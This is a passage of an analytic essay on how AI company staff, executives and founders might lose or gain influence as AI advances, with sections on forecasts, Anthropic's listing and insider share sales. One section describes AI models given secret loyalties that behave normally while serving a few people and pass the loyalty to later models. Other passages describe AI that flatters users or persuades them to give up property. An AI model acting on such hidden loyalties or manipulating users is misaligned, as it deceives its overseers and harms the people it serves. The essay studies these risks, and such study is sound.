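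Competition mostly moves influence from one developer to another, or to cloud companies and business customers. Cheaper AI doesn't restore bargaining power to workers who have lost it, and may even lead their employers to replace them sooner. A small lead also makes slowing down expensive, because if the leading developer released nothing new for three or four months, a free model might match its best product. Developers could therefore lose much of their influence over the direction of AI while remaining rich.

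### Their own AI systems

At AI companies, the engineers and researchers who build the models may become replaceable quite early. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones by asking whom a company would rather fire:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it.
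- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

These definitions come close to measuring researchers' bargaining power. A company could lose its lead if its researchers left today, so they can threaten to leave, perhaps to demand a slowdown. Once the company has a Superhuman AI Researcher, it could lose all of them and still outperform a rival that employed the best people in the world but had no AI. A company could meet any of these definitions without firing anyone, and human researchers might still add something alongside AI.

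Researchers would probably become replaceable before executives, partly because their work is easier to check. A company can test whether a program runs or whether a new training method produces a better model, so it can more easily train AI on such work and trust the results. AI companies also understand research better than any other job and gain the most from speeding it up.

An executive's decisions are harder to judge as right or wrong, and skill is only part of the job. A chief executive also has the authority to sign contracts, spend money and decide what the company's AI works on. An AI system that was better at all this would gain that authority only if someone gave it to the system. The board or shareholders can remove an executive, but at some companies the founders hold enough votes to prevent it.

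### When might this happen?

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down a lot. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

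They changed their minds mainly because of an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

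They then projected the date in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, and so does extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated. Extending developers' reports of how much AI speeds up their staff gives mid-2028. A more detailed model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027, or somewhat later if also adjusted to match the slower progress of the previous May.

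The dates are very uncertain. All these methods rely on limited data, some of it reported by the companies themselves, and the forecasters warn that they published quickly and may have made mistakes. Their forecasts have also changed a lot. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Earlier in the year, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was only about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Still, if the forecasts are roughly right, AI researchers could lose their bargaining power years before nurses or builders do.

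Sam Altman expects AI to take over his own job too. In a 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he said it would be shameful if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. Altman was describing an ambition, and someone who looks forward to handing over his job is unlikely to see that as a personal loss. Whether he would lose influence depends on whether people could still take the job back.

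Executives could also lose influence while keeping their jobs. Suppose AI researchers propose 200 experiments a day, another AI system summarises them, and the chief executive approves the list. If she has let her human researchers go, she has no one independent to check the summary or suggest a different plan. Losing staff may look like a gain for executives at first and only later leave them dependent on systems they can't check. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher reliably do what its developers intend, so executives might come to depend on AI they had good reason not to trust.

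### A small group inside the company

Executives might instead gain the influence that their staff lose. Large projects have always needed many people, some of whom could refuse to take part or could tell outsiders what was going on. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. If AI could do most of the work, a few leaders could run a project of that size without persuading anyone else that it was a good idea.

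*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how such a group might seize power over a country. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* describes several ways this could happen. Officials could have military AI trained to obey a particular leader instead of the law. A company or country far ahead in hacking could take over or disable other countries' military systems. Or a few people could give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they behaved normally while serving those people's interests.

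Secret loyalties are the most relevant to AI companies. Today, someone who wanted to build one into a leading model would probably need help from several engineers, any of whom could object or go to the press. If AI systems did the engineering, the plan might need only one person with enough access. Compromised models could also pass the loyalty on to later models they helped build. Outsiders would struggle to detect it, especially if the company's private models were much better than anything the outsiders had.

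Hadshar also imagines a slower scenario in which no one stages a coup. A US company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The government then brings all American AI development under a nine-seat council. Apex gets three of the seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. By 2035, Apex and one other company control most of what the council knows, and their executives could take over the council but have no need to. Hadshar calls the story very stylised, so its dates are only illustrative.

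In both versions, most insiders lose influence. Staff lose their jobs or their leverage, directors can no longer tell what is happening, and shareholders may own part of a company they can't influence. The few people at the top gain influence, at least at first, so losing it would not give them a reason to stop.

Such a group would also face obstacles. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and auditors could look for hidden loyalties before a company deployed its models. Hadshar points out that most powerful people also have a selfish reason to prevent this outcome, because they might lose to their rivals. If ten executives each had a one-in-ten chance of ending up in control, nine of them would lose. This is one of the few cases where something like the shared-fate argument could work early, provided the executives are realistic about their chances.

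### Would the people at the top ever lose influence?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues, against Kulveit and colleagues, that people who own and direct well-behaved AI may never lose influence to it. If AI replaces workers, the income that had gone to wages would by default go to whoever owns the computers, factories and land. Some of these owners would be human, and their AI could invest the money for them. Even if AI systems earned wages of their own, companies could keep making more computers until competition pushed those wages down to what it costs to run the systems. Governments could also tax them. On this view, the danger is that a few people end up with almost everything, not that everyone loses control.

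The argument about politics is similar. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and dozens of people control them. If AI does what its owners want, it will advise these people honestly and extremely capably, and warn them when they are about to lose control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* therefore doubts that they would compete so fiercely that they all lost. It guesses that everyone losing control of well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what people intend.

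The objection also distinguishes delegating from losing control. People who hire an excellent lawyer still control their own affairs and probably achieve more than they would alone. If AI understood its owners' interests and pursued them well, refusing to delegate to it could be a mistake.

Competition is the main reason to doubt this. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a firm that insists on human judgment will lose ground to one that doesn't. A reply in the same notes is that the leading firms could agree on limits, because they would face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose two companies each earn 3 units a year while both keep people in charge of major decisions. If one of them stops, it earns 5 in the first year, but its rival then does the same and both earn 1 a year afterwards. The company that breaks the agreement gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. Neither company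 gains overall by breaking it, as long as each year has at least an even chance of being followed by another like it.

That agreement becomes harder to keep as the number of companies grows, because any of them might cheat and some cheating might go unnoticed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the best case it can against its own position by imagining about 20 leading AI companies in several competing parts of the world, with hundreds more adapting their models for particular customers. In this scenario, the companies win business by offering AI that flatters its users and makes more decisions for them. Many users don't want to hear that they are giving up too much, so they choose AI that plays down the risk. Cautious people still own shares, but they use AI less and start fewer companies, so their part of the economy shrinks.

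A cautious owner can lose power relative to others even if no one takes anything from her. If her assets grow by 5% a year and the economy grows by 20%, she gets richer every year, but her share of the economy halves in just over five years. This relative disempowerment could happen to a founder as well as to an aristocrat.

How likely this is depends partly on how many developers can keep up. While open models are three to six months behind, there are probably more decision-makers than the dozens the objection assumes. If one developer pulled far ahead, agreement would matter less, but its leaders would be in a much better position to take power from everyone else. So the objection is persuasive for a few owners if there is little competition and AI is reliable. It is much less persuasive for an ordinary researcher, a minor shareholder or the head of a company in tenth place.

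Another criticism of the gradual scenarios is that the people in them resist too little. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe developments that reinforce one another but leave out those that would counteract them, such as political movements and open conflict. People might also react before AI can do what they fear, just as customers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička calls a similar break in society, caused by the expectation of very powerful AI, a "social singularity".

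This would make developers lose influence earlier, because voters and officials would act on what they expected AI to do. The US government's actions in 2026 partly fit that pattern, since it intervened long before AI had replaced most workers. But Jedlička gives no dates or probabilities, and his historical comparisons illustrate how societies can change course but don't show that they will. A political backlash could also strengthen whichever developers the government trusted most.

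### How a fast transition would change the order

The table shows the order that seems most likely if AI keeps improving without a deliberate slowdown. So far, only the losses to governments and competitors are noticeable.

| Who loses influence | Who gains it | Likely timing | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that resist their government | Officials and more cooperative developers | Since February 2026 | Courts, new laws or a change of policy |
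| Developers of the best closed models | Makers of open models, cloud companies and business customers | Under way, with open models three to six months behind in December 2026 (Raschka) | A ban on open models, or one developer pulling far ahead |
| Engineers and researchers at AI companies | Executives who direct AI systems | 2027 or 2028, if Lifland and colleagues are right | Slower progress or a deliberate pause |
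| Most executives, directors and shareholders | A small group of leaders | After AI replaces most research staff, perhaps around 2030 | Audits, security and resistance from rivals |
| The top leaders and largest owners | AI systems that no one effectively controls | Last, and possibly never | How reliable AI is and how strongly competition favours delegation |

A fast transition would push these dates together. If Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrived before 2028, within a year or two AI would become able to replace researchers, most office workers and much of the work of executives. Hospitals and ministries would take longer to actually replace people than AI companies would, because they have to rewrite their procedures and buy new systems, while AI companies already use their own models for research. Staff at AI companies could therefore lose their leverage first, even as their employers became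 more powerful.

A lead over competitors would also matter more. If AI made research at the leading company five times as fast, a three-month lead would equal 15 months of progress at today's pace. Competitors that had seemed close might fall too far behind to matter, and the leader would have less reason to keep an agreement with them. A small group at that company could gain control while open models were still only a few months behind in calendar time.

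A faster transition would somewhat strengthen the shared-fate argument, because any harm to developers would follow sooner. But it would also give insiders and governments less time to notice what was happening to everyone else and change course. Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, for example, began in March 2026, and the appeals court did not rule until late September. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from replacing programmers to outperforming people at almost everything in less than a year.

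## Can insiders sell their stakes before they are affected?

By late November 2026, founders, staff and early investors at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold roughly $23 billion of shares, before AI had visibly harmed any of them. Anthropic's founders and staff still owned far more than they had sold, partly because most of their remaining shares were covered by lock-ups, which bar insiders from selling for a set time after a listing.

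How much these sales weaken the shared-fate argument depends on how easily insiders can leave before the harm arrives. An engineer whose wealth is tied up in her company shares whatever happens to it, unless she can sell first and put the money into a house, government bonds or farmland. She can also resign. But selling protects only her wealth, so it wouldn't save her from a catastrophe that killed everyone, and the money might buy less than she expects in a society that AI has transformed.

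### How shares become cash

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, or in options to buy shares at a fixed price. These usually vest over several years, so an employee earns them gradually and loses any unvested ones if she leaves early. If an engineer receives 40,000 shares that vest evenly over four years and resigns after three, she keeps 30,000. She can hold her vested shares after she leaves, or sell them while she still works there.

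While the company is private, though, those 30,000 shares are hard to sell, because they don't trade on a stock exchange and the company can usually block a sale to an outsider. Most staff have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which they can sell some of their shares at a set price to investors or back to the company (a buyback). The company decides when to hold the sale, who may take part and how much each person may sell.

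Companies have their own reasons to arrange these sales. Staff may owe tax on shares before they can sell any to pay the bill, and people whose wealth exists only on paper can become frustrated (Wilson, 2026, *AI liquidity*). A tender offer eases both problems and makes it easier to keep staff.

A stock market listing, or initial public offering (IPO), gives insiders much more opportunity to sell. The company sells new shares to the public, and existing holders can sell some of theirs in the same deal. A lock-up temporarily bars them from selling the rest, to prevent heavy selling from sinking the price. Once it ends, insiders can sell on the exchange, but the law forbids them to trade on important information the company hasn't made public. An engineer may therefore be barred from selling in response to an alarming secret test result, but can usually sell because of a general pessimism about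 AI.

Staff at Google DeepMind can already sell their shares on the public market, because Alphabet has been listed for many years. SpaceX, which has its own AI division, listed in June 2026. OpenAI, which had relied on private sales, filed draft papers for a listing that month.

### Private sales at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's best-documented sale took place in October 2025 at a $500 billion valuation (Ghaffary, 2025, *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX*). More than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, adds that OpenAI had tripled the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million. About 75 people sold the full $30 million. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years, so many were selling for the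 first time since ChatGPT's release.

The 75 people at the limit must have received about $2.25 billion, roughly a third of the total. The others averaged about $8 million each. OpenAI raised the limit because investors asked it to, which suggests that investors wanted to buy more shares than staff could sell under the old rules.

In August 2026 OpenAI completed a slightly larger deal. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) reports that current and former staff sold about $7 billion of shares at a valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI bought these shares itself, whereas investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank were the buyers in earlier sales.

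Who carries the risk after a sale depends on the buyer. If SoftBank buys an engineer's shares, it takes over her stake in OpenAI's future. If OpenAI buys them back, the remaining shareholders each own slightly more of a company that has less cash, so colleagues who didn't sell become a little more exposed.

Wilson cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion over the five years to June 2026. More than $9 billion of this went to OpenAI's employees, in at least eight sales. That leaves less than $5 billion for Anthropic's employees and the two companies' investors. Adding OpenAI's August buyback and the nearly $2 billion that Anthropic's founders sold in November brings the total to about $23 billion. The total excludes any shares Anthropic's staff have sold on the stock market, for which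 there are no public figures.

Anthropic began letting staff sell shares later, partly because it is a younger company. It held its first buyback in May 2025, when it was about four years old and investors valued it at $58 billion. It arranged another sale in early 2026, after a funding round that valued it at $350 billion. Long-serving staff at both companies had chances to sell shares long before the public could buy them.

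### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on Thursday, November 19, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) covered the trading that day. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the first day on Wednesday, possibly because Anthropic set the price, $83 a share, that evening.

Anthropic's seven co-founders each sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million, or $1.96 billion in total, according to the final prospectus as reported in Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Anthropic announced that existing holders sold 23,648,646 shares, which is exactly seven times each founder's sale. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also gives about $280 million each.

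An earlier figure of about $1.75 billion was an estimate. On November 10, Anthropic was proposing a price between $70 and $78 a share. At the midpoint of $74, each founder would have received about $250 million. Investors then ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, and the price rose.

The founders' sales made up only about 2% of the deal. Anthropic itself received $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion that investors paid, before fees. The listing was mainly a way for the company to raise money.

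Novaknown emphasises that the founders had fixed their price before the public could trade. The shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $81.91 by the close on November 24, a 27% loss for people who bought at the opening. The fixed price protected the founders from this fall, but each would have received about $96 million more by selling at the opening price.

The prospectus also let other insiders start selling as soon as trading opened, but only a tenth of what the lock-up covered, which came to at most 315 million shares between them. These insiders were directors and officers who weren't founders, and current and former employees and consultants. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, that many shares would have been worth about $31 billion, more than twice what insiders at both companies had taken out in the five years to June.

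Employees and consultants don't have to report their trades, so no one outside the company knows how many shares they sold. MarketWatch notes that 857 million shares changed hands that day, but the sellers could have been staff, or investors who had just bought at $83.

The other insiders' shares become available in stages. The table combines the dates and amounts that MarketWatch and Novaknown took from the prospectus.

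| Date | Holders who can sell | Shares released |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | Non-founder directors and officers, current and former staff, consultants | Up to 315 million |
| December 15 | Larger holders | Up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | Further release | Up to 303 million |
| January 19 | Further release | Up to 353 million |
| February 2 | Further release | Up to 353 million |
| Shortly after the results for 2026 | Several groups, including employees, who can sell another 35% of their shares | About 1.7 billion |
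| About mid-May 2027 | Founders, who can sell 29% of their shares | About 480 million |

More releases follow later in 2027, roughly every two weeks after each earnings report, until holders can sell everything. The founders' lock-up is stricter than their employees'. Employees could sell a tenth of their shares immediately and will be able to sell nearly half by the second of these releases, probably in early 2027. The founders sold 1.4% in the IPO and must wait about 180 days to sell more.

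### How long the lock-ups matter

If people lose power gradually, a lock-up of this length makes little difference. Anthropic's founders could sell all their shares by about the end of 2027. Even if people lost control in 2030, the early end of Andrew Critch's forecast, the founders would have had about two years to sell them.

In a fast transition, the lock-up could matter more. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027, perhaps within months of the founders' first chance to sell again. Founders have the most influence over the company, but the lock-up would leave a founder who became frightened in March 2027 with nearly all of her shares, while an employee might already have sold almost half.

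After the lock-ups end, the share price becomes the main obstacle. One founder can sell her whole stake over a few months, but all the insiders would need an enormous number of buyers to sell at once. The lock-ups cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that holders could still acquire through options and similar rights, or about 18 times the number traded on the busy first day. If insiders rushed to sell because they had learned something alarming, other investors would probably notice, and the price could collapse before most insiders had sold.

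Selling therefore works best for people who do it early and slowly, while everyone else is still optimistic. These conditions could last a long time under relative disempowerment, because investors might keep paying high prices for AI shares while workers and citizens lose power.

Index funds also make selling easier. These funds have to buy shares in every company on a given list, whatever their managers think of the price. Many use lists from the financial firm MSCI, which planned to add Anthropic at the close of trading on November 30. Index funds hold many ordinary people's savings, including pensions. When insiders sell to them, some of the financial risk moves from the people who build AI to savers who have no say in how it is built, although those savers also gain if the shares rise.

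### Control without ownership

A founder who sells shares normally gives up votes as well, but Anthropic's structure largely avoids this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, which belongs to a company set up by the seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. It has no economic rights, so owning it doesn't give the founders any of the profits.

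The founders can sell their ordinary Class A stock. Together they held about 12% of Anthropic's issued shares after the IPO. If they all sold nine-tenths of their holdings when the lock-ups ended, they would own little more than 1% of the company but still have 50.1% of the general votes.

The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* compares Anthropic with Meta and Snap, whose founders Mark Zuckerberg and Evan Spiegel also have extra votes. Anthropic has separated votes from financial value more completely than is usual. In most cases, the extra votes come with shares that also have financial value, so a founder who sells enough of them loses control.

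The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, meaning their finances shouldn't depend on how the company performs. The founders' 50.1% of the vote applies only to the remaining directors and to other general votes.

Employees have some power in this structure too. Anthropic planned to issue them Class E shares, which have no economic rights and can vote only on certain matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely, with the trust taking over once enough of them leave.

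A founder who wants to reduce her financial risk can therefore sell shares and stay at the company. Leaving would weaken the founders' control of it, so she has a reason to remain in charge even after moving most of her money elsewhere.

Together, Amazon and Google have more money at risk in Anthropic than its founders do, but much less formal control. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts their combined stakes at about $316 billion, more than twice the founders' $142 billion. Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have almost no voting rights, although they may have influence in other ways, for example by supplying computing power.

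A founder who has sold her shares might be more reckless about failures that would hurt shareholders, such as a disastrous accident followed by lawsuits, because she has less to lose. Selling is less likely to make her more reckless about gradual disempowerment. If Anthropic's AI replaces millions of workers profitably, the company's shares will probably rise, so owning them gives a founder no financial reason to prevent it.

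Owning shares can give insiders a reason to go faster. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. A slowdown could therefore cost anyone who still owns a large stake a lot of money. A founder who had sold most of her shares but kept her vote would lose less money by slowing down. Whether she would slow down depends on what else she cared about, including her position and the company's success.

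Insiders' ability to sell their shares weakens the shared-fate argument mainly where the harm would eventually reach shareholders. It matters less where shareholders would profit from what harms everyone else, because holding shares would do little to restrain insiders in that case.

### Why many insiders still own most of their shares

Insiders haven't always sold when they could. Investors reportedly wanted to buy $5–6 billion of shares in Anthropic's staff sale in early 2026, but employees sold less than that. According to 金融界, some may have expected a higher price after the listing.

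A few months later, private trading implied that Anthropic was worth $1.2 trillion, 550% more than a year earlier. Even so, *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reports that brokers could find almost no one willing to sell. Even after the price fell in November, shares held by employees who had waited were probably worth more than twice as much as in the early-2026 sale.

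This is good evidence that they weren't desperate to get out. It is weaker evidence that they intended to stay invested for long, since someone who expects an IPO within a year can plan to sell and still turn down an early offer. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, so those who had waited to sell on the market could get some of their money immediately.

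Some employees couldn't have sold more because their shares hadn't vested. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held $232 billion of equity. That is about $44 million each on average, but early employees hold much more than recent recruits, and the total doesn't show how much had vested. An engineer who joined in 2026 might hold a lot of equity but be able to sell very little of it.

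Unvested shares also give people a reason to stay at the company. If an employee has $5 million of vested shares and another $5 million due over the next three years, she can sell the vested shares but has to stay to get the rest. This might keep a worried researcher working on something she would otherwise quit. It might also make her reluctant to object publicly, if she thought she could be fired for it. The effect is strongest just after the share price has risen, when unvested shares are worth the most.

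Holders also lose money when the price falls. Between the first trade and the close on November 24, each founder's remaining shares lost about $7 billion in value but were still worth about $19 billion. The loss was 25 times what each founder had received from selling.

Employees with old options can still profit after much larger falls in the share price. Staff held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). If Anthropic's share price fell 90% from $83, an option at that average price would still be worth more than $5. People who received options or shares more recently would usually lose a larger part of their gains.

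The percentage of shares someone has sold can be a misleading guide to how much financial risk they still face. Each founder sold only about 1.4% of their shares, but $280 million is enough to live very comfortably for life, even if Anthropic later goes bankrupt. The first few million dollars do more for a person's security than the next few billion. The founders have therefore already escaped much of the ordinary financial risk of running a company, even though they have kept nearly all their shares.

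The same is true of many OpenAI employees. Someone who sold the full $30 million in 2025 may still have most of her wealth in OpenAI, but she can pay for a house or retire even if the company fails. An employee who has never sold, or whose shares haven't vested, doesn't have this protection. So a collapse in the share price could seriously hurt junior staff but leave their senior colleagues still wealthy.

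### The founders' giving pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to philanthropic causes. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that the pledges are not legally binding, as Anthropic acknowledged in its filing. The founders could change their minds, give the money away slowly or choose causes they would have supported anyway.

If the founders keep their pledges, about $4 billion of the roughly $19 billion that each held on November 24 would remain for personal use. That is still a vast fortune, but a founder who expects to give away the rest has less selfish reason to worry about Anthropic's share price.

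She might still care about the price if the money is meant to pay for research on diseases or AI safety, because a higher price would fund more of it. This could make her more willing to take risks with the company, because she believes the proceeds will do good, or more willing to slow down, because she would rather help people directly than through a later donation. The pledges don't show which is more likely.

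The founders' pledges to give to charity make future sales harder to interpret. A charity usually can't spend shares until someone sells them, so the founders or the organisations they support will probably need to sell billions of dollars' worth. In 2027 an outsider might see a founder sell a quarter of her holding and assume she had lost faith in Anthropic, when she was starting to keep her pledge.

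### Fear or ordinary diversification?

Most of these sales have an ordinary explanation. Suppose an employee has $10 million of shares in her company and $100,000 in the bank. Even if she thinks the company will do brilliantly, she has good reason to sell some shares and spread the money across other assets (diversification), because if the company failed she would lose her job and nearly all her savings at once. She might also want to buy a house or need cash for a tax bill.

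Someone selling out of fear would probably behave differently. She might sell as much as the rules allowed at every opportunity, accept a poor price and move the money into assets that didn't depend on AI. She might also resign. None of these signs is conclusive on its own, but together they would be hard to explain as routine financial planning.

The little that Anthropic's leaders have disclosed looks more like diversification. The founders sold a small part of their holdings. Novaknown found that, as of November 26, none of the company's eight officers and directors had reported selling shares on the open market. One director, Chris Liddell, had spent about $5 million buying shares at the IPO price. This evidence is fairly weak, because founders who try to sell much of their stake in an IPO can scare off investors, and a lock-up prevented Anthropic's founders from selling more afterwards.

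The OpenAI figures are even harder to interpret. Someone who wanted to sell $31 million of shares and someone who wanted to sell $300 million would both be among the 75 people who reached the limit. An outsider also can't tell from the number of sellers how many eligible employees kept all their shares. To judge whether staff were worried, an outsider would need to know how much each person owned, could have sold and did sell.

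Even clear evidence that an insider sold out of fear wouldn't show what they were afraid of. At the November 24 price, Anthropic was worth about 40 times its sales over the previous year, which some investors thought was far too expensive. An employee could agree with them, or worry about cheaper competitors, without expecting AI to harm anyone. Bank executives' share sales before the 2008 financial crisis are hard to interpret for the same reason.

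A person who expected gradual disempowerment might even prefer to keep her shares. If income moved from wages to the owners of AI, Anthropic stock might be among the better things to own while property rights survived. Keeping the shares would then suggest pessimism about everyone else's prospects. But someone who expected AI to progress slowly might sell because she thought the shares were overpriced.

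Later public reports will help a little, though they won't cover most employees. In mid-May 2027 each founder will be able to sell shares worth about $5.6 billion at the November 24 price, and Dario and Daniela Amodei will have to disclose what they sell. Small sales would make it harder to argue that they were trying to escape. Large sales would be ambiguous unless the Amodeis also disclosed where the money went, because a founder giving billions to charity could report the same trade as one preparing for a disaster.

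## Would money protect someone who has left?

An insider who sells her shares and resigns is protected only if the money keeps its value and nobody takes it from her. OpenAI once told investors in its for-profit arm to think of their investment as something like a donation, because it was "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the work people do.

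Companies have legal reasons to list every way investors could lose money, so the warning is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed. OpenAI also capped investors' profits at the time, and later dropped the cap. In a letter quoted in *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many, and that everyone would now hold ordinary stock. The insiders who have sold roughly $23 billion of shares presumably expect money to stay useful for at least some years.

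### Why early wealth could count for more

People receive income from working or from owning capital, which includes machines, buildings, software and shares in the companies that own them. In rich countries, capital has historically earned 20% to 40% of all income. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel expect this share to approach 100% if AI and robots become able to do all human work.

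Until now, capital has needed people to operate it. Someone with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so each extra machine per worker earns its owner less, while having more machines to use makes workers more valuable. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports this, at least for the United States. This evidence is one reason Trammell and Patel think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he argued that inequality tends to keep growing as the rich accumulate capital. They think his argument will probably hold in the future, because robots that need no operators would stay useful however many there were.

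Rich people also tend to save more, and they can invest in private companies that are closed to small investors. These companies hold 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Someone who started with nothing could no longer catch up by earning a high salary or founding a company, because AI would do that work better.

Money might also buy results more reliably than it does now. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX had the stronger team and pulled far ahead. If both could have rented the same excellent AI engineers, the richer company would have had a better chance. On this view, an insider who sells her shares today has made her fortune near the end of the period when people could do so by working.

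Someone who has left might not need much money. In *Open Thread 415*, the blogger Scott Alexander calculates that if the economy grew a hundredfold, $25,000 of stock would become $2.5 million. People with no savings could keep their present standard of living if 1% of wealth reached them through charity or welfare. In the US, about 2% of income already goes to charity and the government redistributes about 25%. If Alexander is right, money would protect insiders, but most other people could be comfortable too. His calculation assumes that stock keeps pace with the economy and that those in power still choose to share wealth.

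Economists have raised several objections to the idea that capital would earn almost all income. One is that if a few important jobs still needed people, spending on those jobs would grow sharply and workers' share of income might even rise. Trammell and Patel accept this for AI that can't replace everyone. In that case early wealth would be less of an advantage, but a retired insider wouldn't become poorer.

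The economist Garett Jones has a more worrying objection for someone living off investments. He claims that capital would earn nothing if it became as plentiful as air. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses this claim in *Dos Capital* and replies that wages would also fall to nothing if AI could replace workers perfectly. In that case, income would probably go to the owners of whatever was still scarce, such as land or energy, and a portfolio of AI shares could do badly.

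Another objection is that machines wear out, which could keep capital's share of income below 100%. The difference between 90% and 100% hardly matters to an individual investor.

### A house, bonds or farmland?

An insider who wants safety might put her money into a house, government bonds or farmland. All three could turn out to be less safe than she expected if AI transformed the economy.

Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house is among the worst kinds of capital to own, because it doesn't help make or run AI. Much of a city home's value comes from being near other people, which might matter less once people no longer worked. She could still live in the house, and that may be all she wants from it.

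Bonds lose value when interest rates rise, and Trammell and Patel expect rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%. If an insider put $10 million into 30-year bonds paying 4% a year and rates then rose to 20%, she could sell them for only about $2 million. If she kept them, she would still receive the promised payments, but other people's investments would be growing much faster.

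Farmland might gain value only much later. Natural resources account for about 5% of the world's income, and that share shows few signs of rising. It could eventually approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories filled the world, but Trammell and Patel think it may stay low for a long time.

Companies are expected to gain most, especially young AI companies that are still private. Dividends should rise, although share prices could fall at the same time. An insider who sells her AI shares to be safe may therefore give up the investment that would have gained most. A fund that owns shares in many companies would be a reasonable compromise, because she would keep part of the gains without depending on a single developer.

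### Who would protect her property?

All this assumes that she can keep what she owns. Kulveit (2026) points out in *Post AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* that a property right is, in practice, often a row in a database run by a state or a company. The right has value because a state is able and willing to enforce it. Economists usually take this enforcement for granted. Kulveit gives the central assumptions of Trammell's essay about a 1-in-100 chance of holding on the current path.

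He illustrates the general problem with a forecast that depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The forecast's real chance of being right could be much higher, because the assumptions may tend to be right or wrong together and the forecast could survive a mistake in one of them. Even so, the calculation is a good reason not to base a retirement plan on a single economic model.

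Lermen (2026) argues in *On Owning Galaxies* that people with property but little power usually lose the property, as the Aztecs lost their gold to the stronger Spanish army. A far more capable AI might not need force, because it could persuade people to sign their property away in a valid contract.

People could do something similar to one another. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* describes a hypothetical in which some French nobles made the law so complicated that the other nobles lost out through due process instead of violence. A retired insider whose bank, lawyer and financial adviser all relied on the same few AI models might struggle to notice that this was happening to her.

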